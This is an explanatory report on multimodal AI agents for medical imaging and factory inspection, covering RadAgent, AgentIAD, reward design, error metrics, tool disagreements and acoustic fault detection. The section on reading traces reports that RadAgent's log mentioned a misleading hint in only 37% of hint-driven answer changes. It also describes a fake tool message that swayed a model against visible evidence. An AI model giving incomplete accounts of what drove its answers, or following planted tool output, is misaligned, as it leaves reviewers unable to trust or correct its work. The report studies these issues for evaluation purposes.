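# Multimodal AI agents in medical imaging and factory inspection: how reliable they are and how people oversee them

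## What is a multimodal agent, and what do clinics and factories ask of it?

A multimodal AI agent is a computer system that takes in images, text and sometimes sound. It chooses a next step, calls other software, reads the result, and repeats this until it answers, acts or hands the case to a person. Developers are building such agents for radiology, where doctors diagnose disease from X-rays and other scans, and for manufacturing inspection, where factories check products for defects before shipping them. Both involve searching many images, most of them normal, for a fault that may be only a few millimetres wide.

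In *Agentic AI in medicine*, a review that provisionally included 557 studies, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that researchers use the word "agent" inconsistently. They therefore selected studies by what each system did rather than what its makers called it, and excluded models that answer in one step. Terminology is also unsettled in manufacturing, where the subtitle of *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (2025) refers to "a plethora of concepts". The distinction matters in practice because a good record for software that only scores images is weak evidence about software that also books the next scan.

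### One chest scan and one circuit board

Suppose a hospital has taken a CT scan of a patient's chest, and there is a small nodule in the right lung. (Computed tomography, or CT, uses X-rays to build a three-dimensional picture, which radiologists read slice by slice.) Suppose a factory has just soldered a circuit board, and one component is slightly crooked.

An image classifier turns a picture into a score or a label in one pass. It might give the scan 0.8 for "nodule" and the board 0.7 for "abnormal". Whoever installs the classifier sets a threshold, and the system flags every case above it. Many industrial detectors learn only from intact products (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *ADClaw*), so the score measures how far a part departs from normal appearance. This method can miss the fault on the example board, because a misplaced component may look normal in each small patch of the image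 the detector compares. Such detectors also do only the task they were trained for. *MMAD* (2024), a test set for industrial inspection, contrasts them with human inspectors, who can write a detailed report.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Given the chest scan and a request for a report, it writes one. The board needs a different prompt. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for small vision-language models, includes a typical one, which tells the model to describe any defect and give its location, such as upper-left or centre. An answer like "The component near the upper-left corner sits at an angle" is much more useful to a repair technician than a score of 0.7.

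It still comes from a single look, though, and Wu and colleagues point out that a model working in one pass cannot inspect an ambiguous region more closely or compare it with the same part of a normal sample. Scans add a further difficulty. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* that most such models work from selected flat images, compressed versions of the scan or text from reports. If the nodule appears on a slice that nobody selected, the model cannot find it, however well it describes pictures.

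An agent runs the model in a loop. *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a large language model (the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots) with access to external tools and some freedom over which actions to take, when and how. A tool is any software the agent can call. Some tools look things up, such as a guideline or a patient's earlier reports. Others do work that language models do badly, such as outlining an organ or measuring a distance. Still others change something outside the agent, for instance by flagging an urgent case or booking an appointment. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal, meets a critical error or reaches its step limit.

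*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for chest CT. The agent first calls a vision-language model for a draft report. Then it works through a checklist of nine categories that radiologists routinely assess, choosing from ten tools for each question. One tool outlines organs, another changes the range of densities displayed, and another extracts a single slice for closer study. The agent keeps notes of what the tools return and writes the final report from them. In the example, the draft might leave out the nodule, and the agent would examine the lung again when it reached the checklist entry on nodules and masses. The tools also include a classifier and several vision-language tools, so an agent often contains the simpler systems and depends on their output.

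The steps for the circuit board look much the same. *AgentIAD* (Miao, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a factory agent that can zoom in on a region, fetch a reference sample for comparison, or search the web when a defect is unfamiliar. *IndusAgent* (2026) lists six tools, including one that measures pixel distances and angles and one that compares similar regions within the same picture. With such tools, an agent could enlarge the crooked component, measure its angle, compare it with a good board and record the result.

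A component's angle alone doesn't show that it is defective, because some components are meant to sit at an angle. Wu and colleagues therefore give their agent rules for each part and images of normal examples, and the agent writes short programs to check a suspected defect against them. For example, it might combine an outline of the component with an earlier map of unusual regions, then measure the overlap.

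*AnomalyClaw* (2026) includes a log of a system inspecting one factory item twice. The detector's score was about 18, well under the calibration median of 40, and the first verdict was "normal". The system then cropped the most suspicious region and passed it to a vision-language model, which identified a linear scratch that the first check of the whole image had missed. The item was defective. The developers chose this example, and the model controlled little of the process, since a stored plan had named the tools in advance and a fixed numerical rule triggered the second inspection.

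Bluethgen and colleagues would place such a system towards the "workflow" end of a spectrum, where programmers set the steps and the model makes limited choices within them. At the other end, the agent plans its own steps. *IndusAgent* falls somewhere between because the model can choose any of its tools, or none, but always works in two rounds.

### From image to consequence

In a hospital, a radiologist reads the scan and signs a report, the report goes to the doctor who ordered the scan, and someone arranges any follow-up, such as a biopsy or another scan in six months.

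Bluethgen and colleagues describe how an agent could join this chain for a chest X-ray. The radiologist opens the case, and the hospital's software notifies the agent. The agent fetches earlier images from the archive, calls a specialised X-ray model to analyse the old and new images together, finds the right report template and fills it in. The radiologist then reviews the draft report. In their lung cancer screening example, the recommendation for follow-up reaches the referring doctor only after the radiologist has signed.

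In another of their sketches, a scheduling agent takes over once the report is finished. It works out the date of the next scan from guidelines and the previous examination, checks which machines and staff are free, contacts the patient with possible times and books the appointment. All of these are designs for what an agent might do, and they give little evidence of how well one would do it.

In a factory, the chain starts with the inspection of a part, which is then accepted, scrapped or sent for rework, meaning repair and another check. The next step, correcting the process that caused the defect, has no close equivalent in the reading room. NVIDIA (2026), which sells hardware and software for such systems, gives a reference example for a circuit-board line. An automated optical inspection machine, a camera station that checks boards, raises an alert. A visual inspection agent examines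 the board again, a robot carries it to rework, and another agent looks for the root cause and writes a report with evidence and a recommended correction. This list of steps comes from an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, and the example describes a design, with no measurements from an independent plant.

Errors spread differently in the two chains. If a chest report omits a nodule, the follow-up never starts, and the same report may later serve as the comparison for the patient's next scan. The harm stays with one person but can last for years. If a factory agent blames the wrong machine, an engineer may adjust equipment that was working properly, which affects every board made afterwards.

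### The vocabulary of error

A miss is a disease finding or product defect that the system passes as normal, and a false alarm is a normal scan or good part that it flags. Factories call a miss an escape and a false alarm overkill or a false reject.

| | System flags the case | System passes the case |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal case | Correct detection | Miss (escape) |
| Normal case | False alarm (overkill, false reject) | Correct pass |

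Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that a system correctly detects. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it correctly passes. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are abnormal. When an engineer lowers a classifier's threshold for flagging a case, sensitivity rises or stays the same and specificity falls or stays the same, so buyers should be suspicious of either number on its own. Prevalence matters because false alarms outnumber correct detections, even at high specificity, when abnormal cases are rare enough.

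These definitions fit yes-or-no answers, but written reports are harder to score. Roschewitz and colleagues used a program to extract 18 common conditions from the text of each report, and checked the reports condition by condition. A single report can therefore contain a correct detection, a miss and a false alarm, while errors about conditions outside those 18 are not counted.

Errors in location cause similar problems in factories. Wu and colleagues show an example in which a single-pass model recognised a bent pin in a box of pushpins but got its location wrong. The model's answer was good enough to decide whether to reject the box, but a worker who relied on it to replace the bent pin would remove a good one.

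### What the two settings share, and where they part

Clinics and factories both look for things that are often rare. In one case in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of quality-improvement problems for AI agents, an electronics line must keep the share of boards rejected at final inspection at or below 2%. Rarity also leaves developers with few examples to work with. Miao and colleagues call the scarcity of defective samples an inherent problem of industrial inspection, and hospitals likewise have few scans of rare diseases. The signs of disease or defects are often small as well. Ye and colleagues describe radiological findings as small or thinly spread through the scan, and Miao and colleagues describe defects in much the same way. Missing them can have very serious consequences, such as a late cancer diagnosis or a faulty brake part on the road.

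False alarms have quite different consequences in factories and clinics. A factory can scrap a doubtful part at a known cost. A hospital can repeat the scan or take a biopsy, but the patient then bears the worry, perhaps more radiation, and the risk of the procedure.

Clinics and factories also differ in how much time they give an agent. *SAEC* (2025) lists real-time response among the demands of manufacturing, and a line that makes two parts a second leaves a single station half a second for each. An agent that calls several tools in turn may not finish in that time. One solution, used in NVIDIA's example, is to have a fast detector check every board and to call the agents only after an alert. The agents can then clear false alarms, but they never see the boards that the detector wrongly passed. *AnomalyClaw* avoids this in the logged case by rechecking an item with a normal score.

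Clinics and factories differ most in what counts as the right answer. In a factory, a specification defines the defect, at least in principle. *工程·新视界｜从“报警”到“判断”* ("From alarm to judgement", 2026), an announcement on the Chinese science-news site 科学网, explains that a departure from normal appearance may be a real defect, a permitted variation or an effect of the lighting, and that the product's specification, tolerances and process requirements determine whether it affects quality. An agent in doubt can take another image under different light, measure the part or ask a person.

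A radiologist often has no such document. Bluethgen and colleagues note that a reference standard for the correct answer can be hard to establish in radiology. A nodule may be cancer or a harmless scar, and finding out may take a biopsy or months of follow-up.

Still, the contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because one person has to write the specification and another has to interpret it. In the project behind the *DMAIC-Bench* case, the team measured how well visual judgements of the boards agreed, using kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.44 at first and 1.00 when the team repeated the study with rewritten accept-and-reject criteria. Labels from before the rewrite would have been a poor standard for scoring any AI system.

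### Four degrees of oversight

Bluethgen and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum. Marking four points on it, based on what a person looks at, helps the people responsible for a clinic or a production line.

| Degree of oversight | Example in a clinic | Example in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every result | A radiologist edits and signs each draft report | An inspector confirms each accept or reject |
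| A person sees exceptions only | A radiologist reads the scans that the system flags or cannot decide | An operator examines the boards that the system flags |
| A person watches totals | A department tracks the share of scans flagged each month | A quality engineer tracks the reject share of each lot |
| Nobody looks | An appointment reminder goes out automatically | A passed part moves on and nobody reviews the decision |

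Review by exception needs a handover rule, which sets when the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Ye and colleagues describe agents that return uncertain decisions to their users, with clinicians keeping final authority. NVIDIA leaves it to the developers of each factory system to define which decisions an operator must review. Under a rule based on uncertainty, a system that misses a fault with high confidence will not hand the case over.

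Totals are an even coarser check. The *DMAIC-Bench* case gives counts for twenty-five consecutive lots, enough to show a jump in the share of boards rejected. But that share can stay steady even when the system rejects the wrong boards.

The degree of oversight can change as a buyer gains confidence. Sight Machine (2026), a vendor of factory software, says its agents begin by recommending settings, and that manufacturers may later let them control particular settings directly. Oversight can also vary between steps within one system. In the scheduling sketch by Bluethgen and colleagues, the agent asks a radiologist to approve the type of scan when needed, a rule-based check covers each referral, and reminders go to patients without anyone reading them first.

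## How does an agent examine an image, step by step?

Miao and colleagues describe the agent's loop formally for AgentIAD, their factory inspection agent, and the same notation fits agents that read medical scans.

Call the record at step *t* the state, $s_t$. It holds the image, every earlier action and every result so far. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns a state into an action. In these systems the policy is a trained model that gives each possible next action a probability, and the software draws one of them:

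$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

If the action is a tool call, the tool runs and returns an observation, $o_{t+1}$. The software then adds the action and the observation to the end of the record:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t \circ (a_t, o_{t+1})$$

For the crooked component on the circuit board, the agent's first action might be to zoom in on the upper-left corner, and the observation would be the enlarged crop. Its next action might be to fetch a picture of a good board. The loop stops when the agent chooses "terminate" and gives its answer.

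The record keeps everything, so a wrong tool result from the second step is still there when the agent picks its tenth action. The draw is also random, so the same agent can take different steps each time it examines the same scan. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest that developers could turn a learned routine into a fixed sequence of steps after training, partly because regulators may want consistent behaviour.

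### RadAgent reads a chest scan

RadAgent, the chest CT agent from the previous section, uses Qwen3-14B as its policy, an open language model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The model works with text, so it receives the scan's file location and whatever the tools return, but never the scan itself.

CT-Chat, a vision-language model for three-dimensional scans, writes the first draft. At each turn after that, Qwen3-14B writes a short structured message containing its current list of findings, the next tool to call and the inputs for that tool. The developers instruct Qwen3-14B to double-check findings with several tools and to settle contradictions by majority. The final report summarises only the last version of the list, so a finding dropped partway through appears only in the log.

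Two of the ten tools use CT-Chat, one to draft reports and the other to answer questions about the whole scan. A different vision-language model, Gemma 3, answers questions about single slices. A classifier gives probabilities for 18 conditions. The other six tools outline organs or fluid, select slices or adjust the display.

Roschewitz and colleagues publish two sample runs, both abridged. In one, CT-Chat's draft mentioned tiny nodules in both lungs, but the classifier gave a nodule a probability of 0.43, which counted as negative. The agent then worked through its checklist by asking CT-Chat one question after another, and it kept the nodules in the final report. The published steps don't show whether or how it resolved the disagreement. The agent also wrote in the report that "devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present". That wording is copied almost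 verbatim from the checklist and doesn't tell the radiologist which device the patient has.

In the other run, the agent recovered from a tool failure. CT-Chat didn't answer the question about devices and returned a request for the scan instead. The agent then extracted five evenly spaced slices and passed them to Gemma 3, whose output listed several catheters, a surgical clip and a possible pacemaker or defibrillator lead. The output also included a note that dedicated heart imaging might be necessary to confirm the lead. The final report kept the word "possible" but left out the note about imaging. The five slices were about fifty slices apart, so the agent could easily have missed a small device between them.

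### Training an agent to use its tools

Roschewitz and colleagues trained this policy by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. RadAgent made eight attempts at each training scan. The method compares each attempt with the rest of its group, as Huai, Yang and Li (2026), in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, set out for a similar agent:

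$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Nobody shows the model a correct sequence of tool calls. Everything therefore depends on the reward.

The main part of RadAgent's reward is report quality, which the developers measure with F1. If a system makes $TP$ correct detections, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses, then

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

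F1 runs from 0 to 1, and people often quote it out of 100. It gives no credit for correctly reporting that something is absent, so a system can't raise its score by listing diseases that a patient doesn't have. The quality reward is the sum of two F1 scores, one for the 18 common conditions and one for every abnormal finding that a language model extracts from the two reports. The second score gives half credit when the condition is right but a detail such as its location is wrong.

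The rest of the reward concerns how the agent uses its tools, and its weights change after 90 of the 150 training steps.

| Part of the reward | What it measures | Weight, first 90 steps | Weight, last 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report quality | Agreement with the original report (sum of two F1 scores) | 1 | 1 |
| Diversity | Share of the available tools that the agent used | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Coherence | Share of calls whose output feeds the report or a later call | 0.5 | 0.2 |
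| Success | Share of calls that ran without an error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tool sequence | A language model's marks for following the checklist and for a sensible order of calls | 0 | 0.2 |

When Roschewitz and colleagues left out the tool-sequence reward, the agent stopped following the checklist and its tool calls became less coherent. When they applied the reward from the first step, it discouraged the agent from trying unusual sequences early on, and report quality fell. They chose the two-phase schedule as a compromise.

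I read this as a warning against taking an orderly trace as a sign of careful work. The agent's examination was orderly because another language model gave it higher scores for order, and rewarding accurate reports hadn't produced that order.

The trained agent also follows a narrower routine than its tools allow. It typically requests the draft report, runs the classifier, and then asks CT-Chat a series of questions. CT-Chat also wrote the draft, so the same model answers most of the questions meant to check it. If CT-Chat misses a faint nodule when drafting the report, it may well miss it again when the agent asks about nodules.

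### How good are the reports?

On the test set of CT-RATE, a public collection of chest scans from one centre, RadAgent beat CT-Chat by 5.8 points on macro-F1 and 5.1 points on micro-F1. Macro-F1 averages the scores of the 18 conditions, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 is a single score computed from the detections and errors for all conditions together, so common conditions affect it most.

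The scores remain low despite those gains. Roschewitz and colleagues also report the gains as relative improvements of 35.4% and 18.6%, which means that macro-F1 rose from about 16 to 22 out of 100 and micro-F1 from about 27 to 33. At a micro-F1 of 33, a system makes a little over four errors (misses and false alarms together) for every correct detection, compared with a little over five for CT-Chat. Some of these apparent errors may not be real, because the systems are scored against the text of the original reports, and a radiologist may have left out a minor finding. Even so, a radiologist would have to read the scan afresh before signing a report of this quality.

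Part of the gain may also come from training on the test's metric, because the reward includes the 18-condition F1 score. Two results suggest this is not the whole explanation. With the same tools and no training, the agent beat CT-Chat on macro-F1. On 3,632 scans from Duke University's hospitals that were not used in training, the agent's micro-F1 was lower than CT-Chat's before training and higher after.

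### What a reviewer can learn from the trace

RadAgent's developers present its log of steps as a major advantage because a clinician can inspect how the agent arrived at each finding. This is useful only if the log reflects what actually produced the finding, and the developers tested whether it does.

A test of RadAgent and CT-Chat used 1,000 scans, with one condition picked for each, and compared each system's normal answer with its answers after a correct hint and a false one. A false hint might be "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification" for a patient without any. Of the answers that were right without a hint, 83.7% of RadAgent's stayed correct after a false hint, compared with 58.9% of CT-Chat's. That is a large improvement, though about one in six of RadAgent's correct answers still became wrong. Doctors who order scans routinely write down what they suspect, so an agent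 that reads their requests will routinely receive hints.

When a hint had changed the answer to the one it suggested, RadAgent's report or log acknowledged the hint in 37.0% of cases, and CT-Chat's reports did so in 0%. The comparison is a bit unfair to CT-Chat, which produces only a report and has no log that could mention a hint. Roschewitz and colleagues also treat the 37.0% as an upper limit, because a language model judged whether each log acknowledged the hint, and it agreed with a second model on 91% of a sample of RadAgent cases.

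If the log mentions the referring doctor's suspicion, the reviewer knows to check that finding with particular care. But the reviewer can't conclude that the suspicion had no effect just because the log omits it, since at least 63% of the hint-driven changes were logged without any mention of the hint.

Ye and colleagues point out that a person can verify a measurement or an organ outline in an agent's log more directly than retrieved background text. A radiologist can lay an outline of fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) over the scan and see at once whether it fits. But RadAgent's log usually consists largely of CT-Chat's written answers, and a radiologist can check "no pleural effusion" only by looking for one. Roschewitz and colleagues imagine a radiologist asking the agent for an outline to confirm a finding. This seems to me a better use of the agent's tools than the routine it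 learned.

Zooming also leaves a record that people can check. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) points out that an explicit crop shows which region an answer is based on, but that region may not contain anything relevant. *CodeV* (2025) measures this by sending each crop to a second model, which judges whether the object in the question is visible. *FaithEyes* (2026) cites research in which only about half of the correctly answered questions had even one tool call that captured the object. These tests used general images, and I wouldn't assume the exact figure holds for medical scans. Still, a reviewer can open a crop and spot an irrelevant one in seconds, whereas no one can check a paragraph of reasoning that quickly.

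Testing the reasoning itself takes more work. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a method for language models answering medical exam questions in text, which deletes one reasoning step at a time, runs the model again and counts how often the answer changes. If removing a step never changes the answer, the model probably didn't use that step to reach it. Basu (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, proposes a version for medical images, which alters a clinical detail in the model's own reasoning, feeds the altered reasoning back and checks whether the answer changes to match. Both methods need many repeat runs, so they are better suited to a hospital choosing a product than to a radiologist in the middle of a shift.

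An agent can reach a wrong answer even when its log is faithful. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), a training environment for medical image agents, includes hard cases in which the agent used its tools correctly and reasoned coherently but still failed.

### AgentIAD inspects a part

AgentIAD is a much smaller system than RadAgent, with a single vision-language model of 3 billion parameters that receives the image directly. Alongside the reference lookup and web search, it has a zoom tool that takes the corners of a box and returns that part of the picture. Zooming should help in factory inspection because many defects are small. In MMAD, the inspection benchmark on which Miao and colleagues trained and tested the agent, the median defect covers 0.58% of the image, equivalent to a square patch about 76 pixels wide in a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

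The first of two training stages was supervised fine-tuning. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write example inspections, including tool calls and reasoning, and trained the model to imitate them. They scored the model only on the last tool call and the final response so that it wouldn't learn to copy false starts.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, again with eight attempts per image. The reward had two parts, perception and behaviour, which were added together. The perception part gave one point for the right verdict, up to one point for putting the box in the right place, and 0.1 for naming the type of defect. To score the box, the program divided the area where the predicted and true boxes overlapped by the total area they covered together, and any result above 0.5 earned the full point. The behaviour part rewarded correct verdicts along the way and the use of tools,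 and subtracted a little for every call beyond one per step.

AgentIAD scored 82.88% on MMAD, 5.92 percentage points above the best earlier method. This score, which Miao and colleagues call classification accuracy, is an average over seven kinds of question, including some about what the object is or does. On whether there is a defect at all, the question that matters most in a factory, AgentIAD scored 69.49%, compared with 68.63% for GPT-4o without tools and 95.24% for human experts. The agent did much better at locating defects, scoring 80.94% against 70.14% for the earlier method.

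In other tests from the same project, which used a different prompt, AgentIAD told defective from normal items with 97.46% accuracy. That is 28 points higher than the project's other measure of what appears to be the same skill, so a buyer would need to know which test better resembles their production line.

The ablations, in which the researchers remove parts of the system to see what each contributes, use this second test.

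| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, reasoning in text, no tools | 47.62% |
| GPT-4o with the same zoom and reference tools, no special training | 70.31% |
| Fine-tuned, zoom only | 92.20% |
| Fine-tuned, normal reference only | 95.52% |
| Fine-tuned, both tools | 95.81% |
| Both tools plus reinforcement learning | 97.46% |

The increase from 47.62% to 92.20% could come from the zoom tool, fine-tuning on inspection images, or both. The base model had neither, and there is no fine-tuned version without tools to separate their effects. GPT-4o's 70.31% suggests that much of the increase came from the fine-tuning.

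The comparison with a normal part seems to matter more than the close-up. Using zoom as well as the reference picture raised average accuracy by only 0.29 points. The gain came entirely from one of the four collections, which focuses on structural and logical faults, and accuracy fell in the other three. The final agent zooms about once per image (6,400 zooms for 6,400 test images) but fetches a reference only 374 times, in about 6% of cases, down from 642 times before reinforcement learning. The agent therefore became more accurate while making fewer tool calls, and it seems to have learned something close to a fixed routine of zooming once and occasionally fetching a reference.

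Miao and colleagues also trained the agent on brain MRI, which uses magnetic fields instead of X-rays. It identified tumours with 91.06% accuracy using zoom alone and 95.50% when it could also search the web, while GPT-4o without tools scored 79.31%. These accuracies make all the systems look better than they are. Judging from the accuracy and F1 scores, roughly three quarters of the test images show a tumour, so a program that answered "tumour" every time would score about 75%. A fairer measure is the area under the curve, the probability that a system ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. By that measure GPT-4o scored 59, not far above the 50 expected by chance, while AgentIAD scored 86 with zoom and 94 with search added. The version with search used it in only 18.2% of cases.

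The benefit of looking things up may not extend to harder diagnoses. *GAZE* (2026) tested agents on rare brain conditions and found that searching the medical literature by keyword can improve the diagnosis but make the agent worse at locating the abnormality.

### When two tools disagree

An agent that uses several tools will eventually get contradictory results, and language models can be quick to accept a tool's result over what the image shows. *ToolGate* (2026) describes an experiment with photographs of objects known to be present. When a fake tool message stated that the object had not been detected, the model's probability of answering that it was visible fell from nearly 1 to 0.142. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised the probability only to 0.461. An inspection agent with the same weakness would miss a plainly visible defect if one faulty detector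 failed to report it.

*RadAgents* (Zhang, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate defence for chest X-rays. (RadAgents and RadAgent are separate systems.) Five specialist agents examine the airway, lungs, heart, diaphragm and everything else. Each follows written procedures, such as dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest and calling the heart enlarged if the ratio exceeds 0.5. A synthesiser agent then combines their results. When the tools disagree, it retrieves the three most similar X-rays and their reports from an archive and uses them to decide.

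In the published example, the agent had to determine whether a patient's windpipe was central. A measuring tool classed it as central, but a vision-language model described it as deviated to the right. Two of the three retrieved patients also had windpipes that deviated to the right, so the agent accepted the vision-language model's answer and marked its confidence as high. I don't find this very convincing, because the other patients' windpipes are evidence only to the extent that their X-rays resemble this one in the relevant spot. The agent also said that the patient's rotation had probably caused an error in the measuring tool's result, but no step in the log had measured rotation, and rotation can also make a central windpipe look displaced.

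The overall results are better than the example. With the same underlying model, *RadAgents* scored 73.6% on 2,500 chest X-ray questions, compared with 66.9% without the retrieved cases and 61.3% for a single agent with no written procedures. But in a closer study of 100 cases, 38 had conflicts between tools, and the synthesiser resolved only 44.7% of these with its standard 8-billion-parameter model. It resolved 26.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 60.5% with a 30-billion-parameter model, which still left 15 conflicts unresolved. These rates are imprecise because they are based on only 38 cases.

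Huai and colleagues instead have their agent learn from experience which tool tends to be right on which kind of question. The agent puts each question to two medical vision-language models, MedGemma and Lingshu. During training, it follows one of them at random when they disagree. It earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct, plus 0.1 each for formatting the tool call and the answer properly.

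This agent answered 73.8% of the 618 questions in CheXbench correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu alone and 66.7% for MedGemma alone. When the two models disagreed and one was right, the agent picked the right one 63.8% of the time, where chance would give 50%. MedRAX, an earlier chest X-ray agent that knows its tools only from their descriptions, picked correctly 57.5% of the time when Huai and colleagues gave it the same tools and model. On the largest group of questions, which call for finer reasoning about the image, the trained agent reached only 56.3%.

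In one example, an untrained agent followed Lingshu, which had given a long and detailed justification, while the trained agent followed MedGemma's brief but correct answer. The trained agent's skill is specific to these two tools. If a supplier updates one of them, the agent's learned preferences will still be based on the old version. When both tools make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to resolve, so neither approach protects against the error.

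### Do more steps make an agent more reliable?

More steps can help because a second look may catch what the first one missed. If two tools each miss 20% of nodules and their misses are independent, only 4% of nodules will be missed by both. If the same model takes both looks, the share missed both times could stay close to 20%. Each added step can also fail. If an agent has to outline an organ, pick a slice, adjust the display and then ask a question, and each step works 95% of the time, the whole chain works about 81% of the time.

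In the test by Huai and colleagues, an untrained agent that consulted both tools and combined their answers scored 69.3%, and MedRAX with the same tools scored 69.6%. Both scored slightly lower than Lingshu alone.

*DeepTumorVQA* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, with 10,000 questions about abdominal CT scans. Without tools or special training, models that work from flat images did little better than guessing when they had to measure something, such as the volume of an organ. Tools that returned perfect measurements, taken from experts' outlines, raised one agent's overall score by about 10 points, to 48.5%. Another model, Meissa-4B, scored 38.2% when it answered directly, but only 31.5% when its tools were limited to cropping the image and looking up medical facts. After training on the questions, it scored 66.3% without tools. Extra steps therefore helped when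 they supplied information the model couldn't get for itself, but lowered scores when they gave it more images it couldn't measure.

Retrieval has a similar limit. When RadAgents retrieved five similar cases instead of three, the share that improved the answer rose from 62% to 65%, but the share that made it worse rose from 14% to 20%.

All of this makes it hard to know what a rise in accuracy after training really reflects. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separate the possibilities by testing the same model twice at each stage of training, with the zoom tool available and without it. The difference between the two scores is then a simple balance:

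$$\text{accuracy with tool} - \text{accuracy without} = \text{wrong answers put right} - \text{right answers spoiled}$$

with both terms on the right as shares of all questions. Across two models and six benchmarks of general images, most of the improvement was there even with the tool switched off. Training had mainly made the models better at the task itself. It also reduced the number of right answers that the tool spoiled, but did little to increase the number of wrong answers that it put right.

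*Ophiuchus* (2025) supports a more favourable view. It outperformed rival medical models that were given the same tools and training data, which its developers attribute to teaching it when to use a tool and how to combine several. The comparison shows that access to tools isn't enough, but it doesn't show how well Ophiuchus would do without them. The published ablations of AgentIAD don't show this for that model either. Hospitals and factories should ask suppliers for test results with the tools switched off, and for separate counts of the answers the tools corrected and the answers they made wrong, because a small net gain can hide many new misses.

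The extra steps also take time. For a typical question from the larger benchmark, RadAgents took 41 seconds and used 164 seconds of processor time, compared with 25 and 50 seconds for a single agent. A radiology department can accept this delay if the agent finishes before the radiologist opens the case. AgentIAD averaged 2.9 seconds per brain scan, almost six times the half-second available on the production line described in the previous section.

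## What do sound and speech add?

RadAgent and AgentIAD work from images and text, but sound can carry information that images and text don't contain. A camera can't show a worn bearing inside a closed motor, but the bearing may make a grinding noise. A radiologist's spoken findings exist only as sound until a person or a program writes them down.

Speech recognition software can turn a recording into a transcript, which the agent reads like any other text. This suits dictation, but it discards tone, hesitation and background noise, and it is useless for the sound of a motor, which contains no words. If the software gets a word wrong, the agent can't detect the error unless it has access to the recording.

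A developer can instead turn the sound into a spectrogram, a picture with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis, and loudness shown as brightness. A steady hum appears as a horizontal line and a click as a vertical one. A vision-language model can process the spectrogram like any other image, but may interpret it poorly if it was trained mostly on photographs.

The model can instead contain an audio encoder, a neural network that converts sound into lists of numbers for other software to compare. In *Anomalous Sound Detection Meets Noise-Aware Self-Supervised Learning*, Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues (2026) worked with three encoders, one of them trained on 272,000 hours of varied audio. All three still use a picture of the sound, because their input is a spectrogram cut into pieces.

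### Listening for a fault

Like many detectors that inspect images, acoustic detectors usually learn from normal examples alone. The main public test of this method is a task in the machine-listening competition DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events). *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest version. For each type of machine, entrants receive 1,000 normal recordings of 6 to 16 seconds. Their system must then give each of 200 test recordings an anomaly score and report a fault when the score exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.

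The organisers supply a simple baseline, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The input is a short stretch of spectrogram: five consecutive time steps with 128 frequency bands each, or 640 numbers. Since the network has practised only on normal sound, it should rebuild normal sound well and unfamiliar sound badly. The anomaly score is the average error:

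$$\text{score} = \text{average of } (\text{input} - \text{rebuilt input})^2$$

A high score means only that the sound is unfamiliar, and a healthy machine can sound unfamiliar if its speed or load changes, someone moves the microphone, or another machine starts up nearby. To test how systems handle such changes, the organisers make 990 of the training recordings under one set of conditions and only 10 under another. The test mixes recordings from both sets without labelling which is which, and the same threshold has to work for all of them.

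*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada et al., 2025) reports the baseline's results for the previous year's task, which tested the same kind of change. The results are areas under the curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Machine | Normal sounds from original conditions | Normal sounds from changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Toy car | 71.05 | 53.32 |
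| Fan | 70.96 | 38.75 |
| Slide rail | 70.10 | 48.77 |
| Bearing | 66.53 | 53.15 |
| Gearbox | 64.80 | 50.49 |
| Valve | 63.53 | 67.18 |
| Toy train | 61.76 | 56.46 |

The fan's score of 38.75 is worse than guessing. A randomly chosen healthy fan under the changed conditions would get a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen faulty one about 61% of the time. The new conditions altered the sound more than the faults did. In a plant, changing the fan's speed would set off a burst of false alarms, and raising the threshold to stop them would cause more real faults to be missed. The 2026 baseline also scored lower under changed conditions for six of seven machines.

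### A second microphone

In 2026 the organisers added a second microphone, placed farther from the machine. It picks up relatively more of the surrounding noise, which helps a system tell which sounds come from elsewhere. In 2025 they had supplied recordings of the machine without the noise, or of the noise without the machine, but a factory can make those only if it can stop the noise or the machine.

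Fujimura and colleagues won with a system that learned to use this second recording. They simulated rooms with noise coming from the four corners. Everyday sounds played 5 centimetres from one microphone, and a second microphone was up to a metre away. An existing encoder converted the clean sound into numbers, and the new model learned to produce the same numbers from only the two noisy recordings. Training therefore required no clean recordings of factory machines, which would have been hard to get. To inspect a machine, the system measures how far a recording's numbers are from those of normal recordings.

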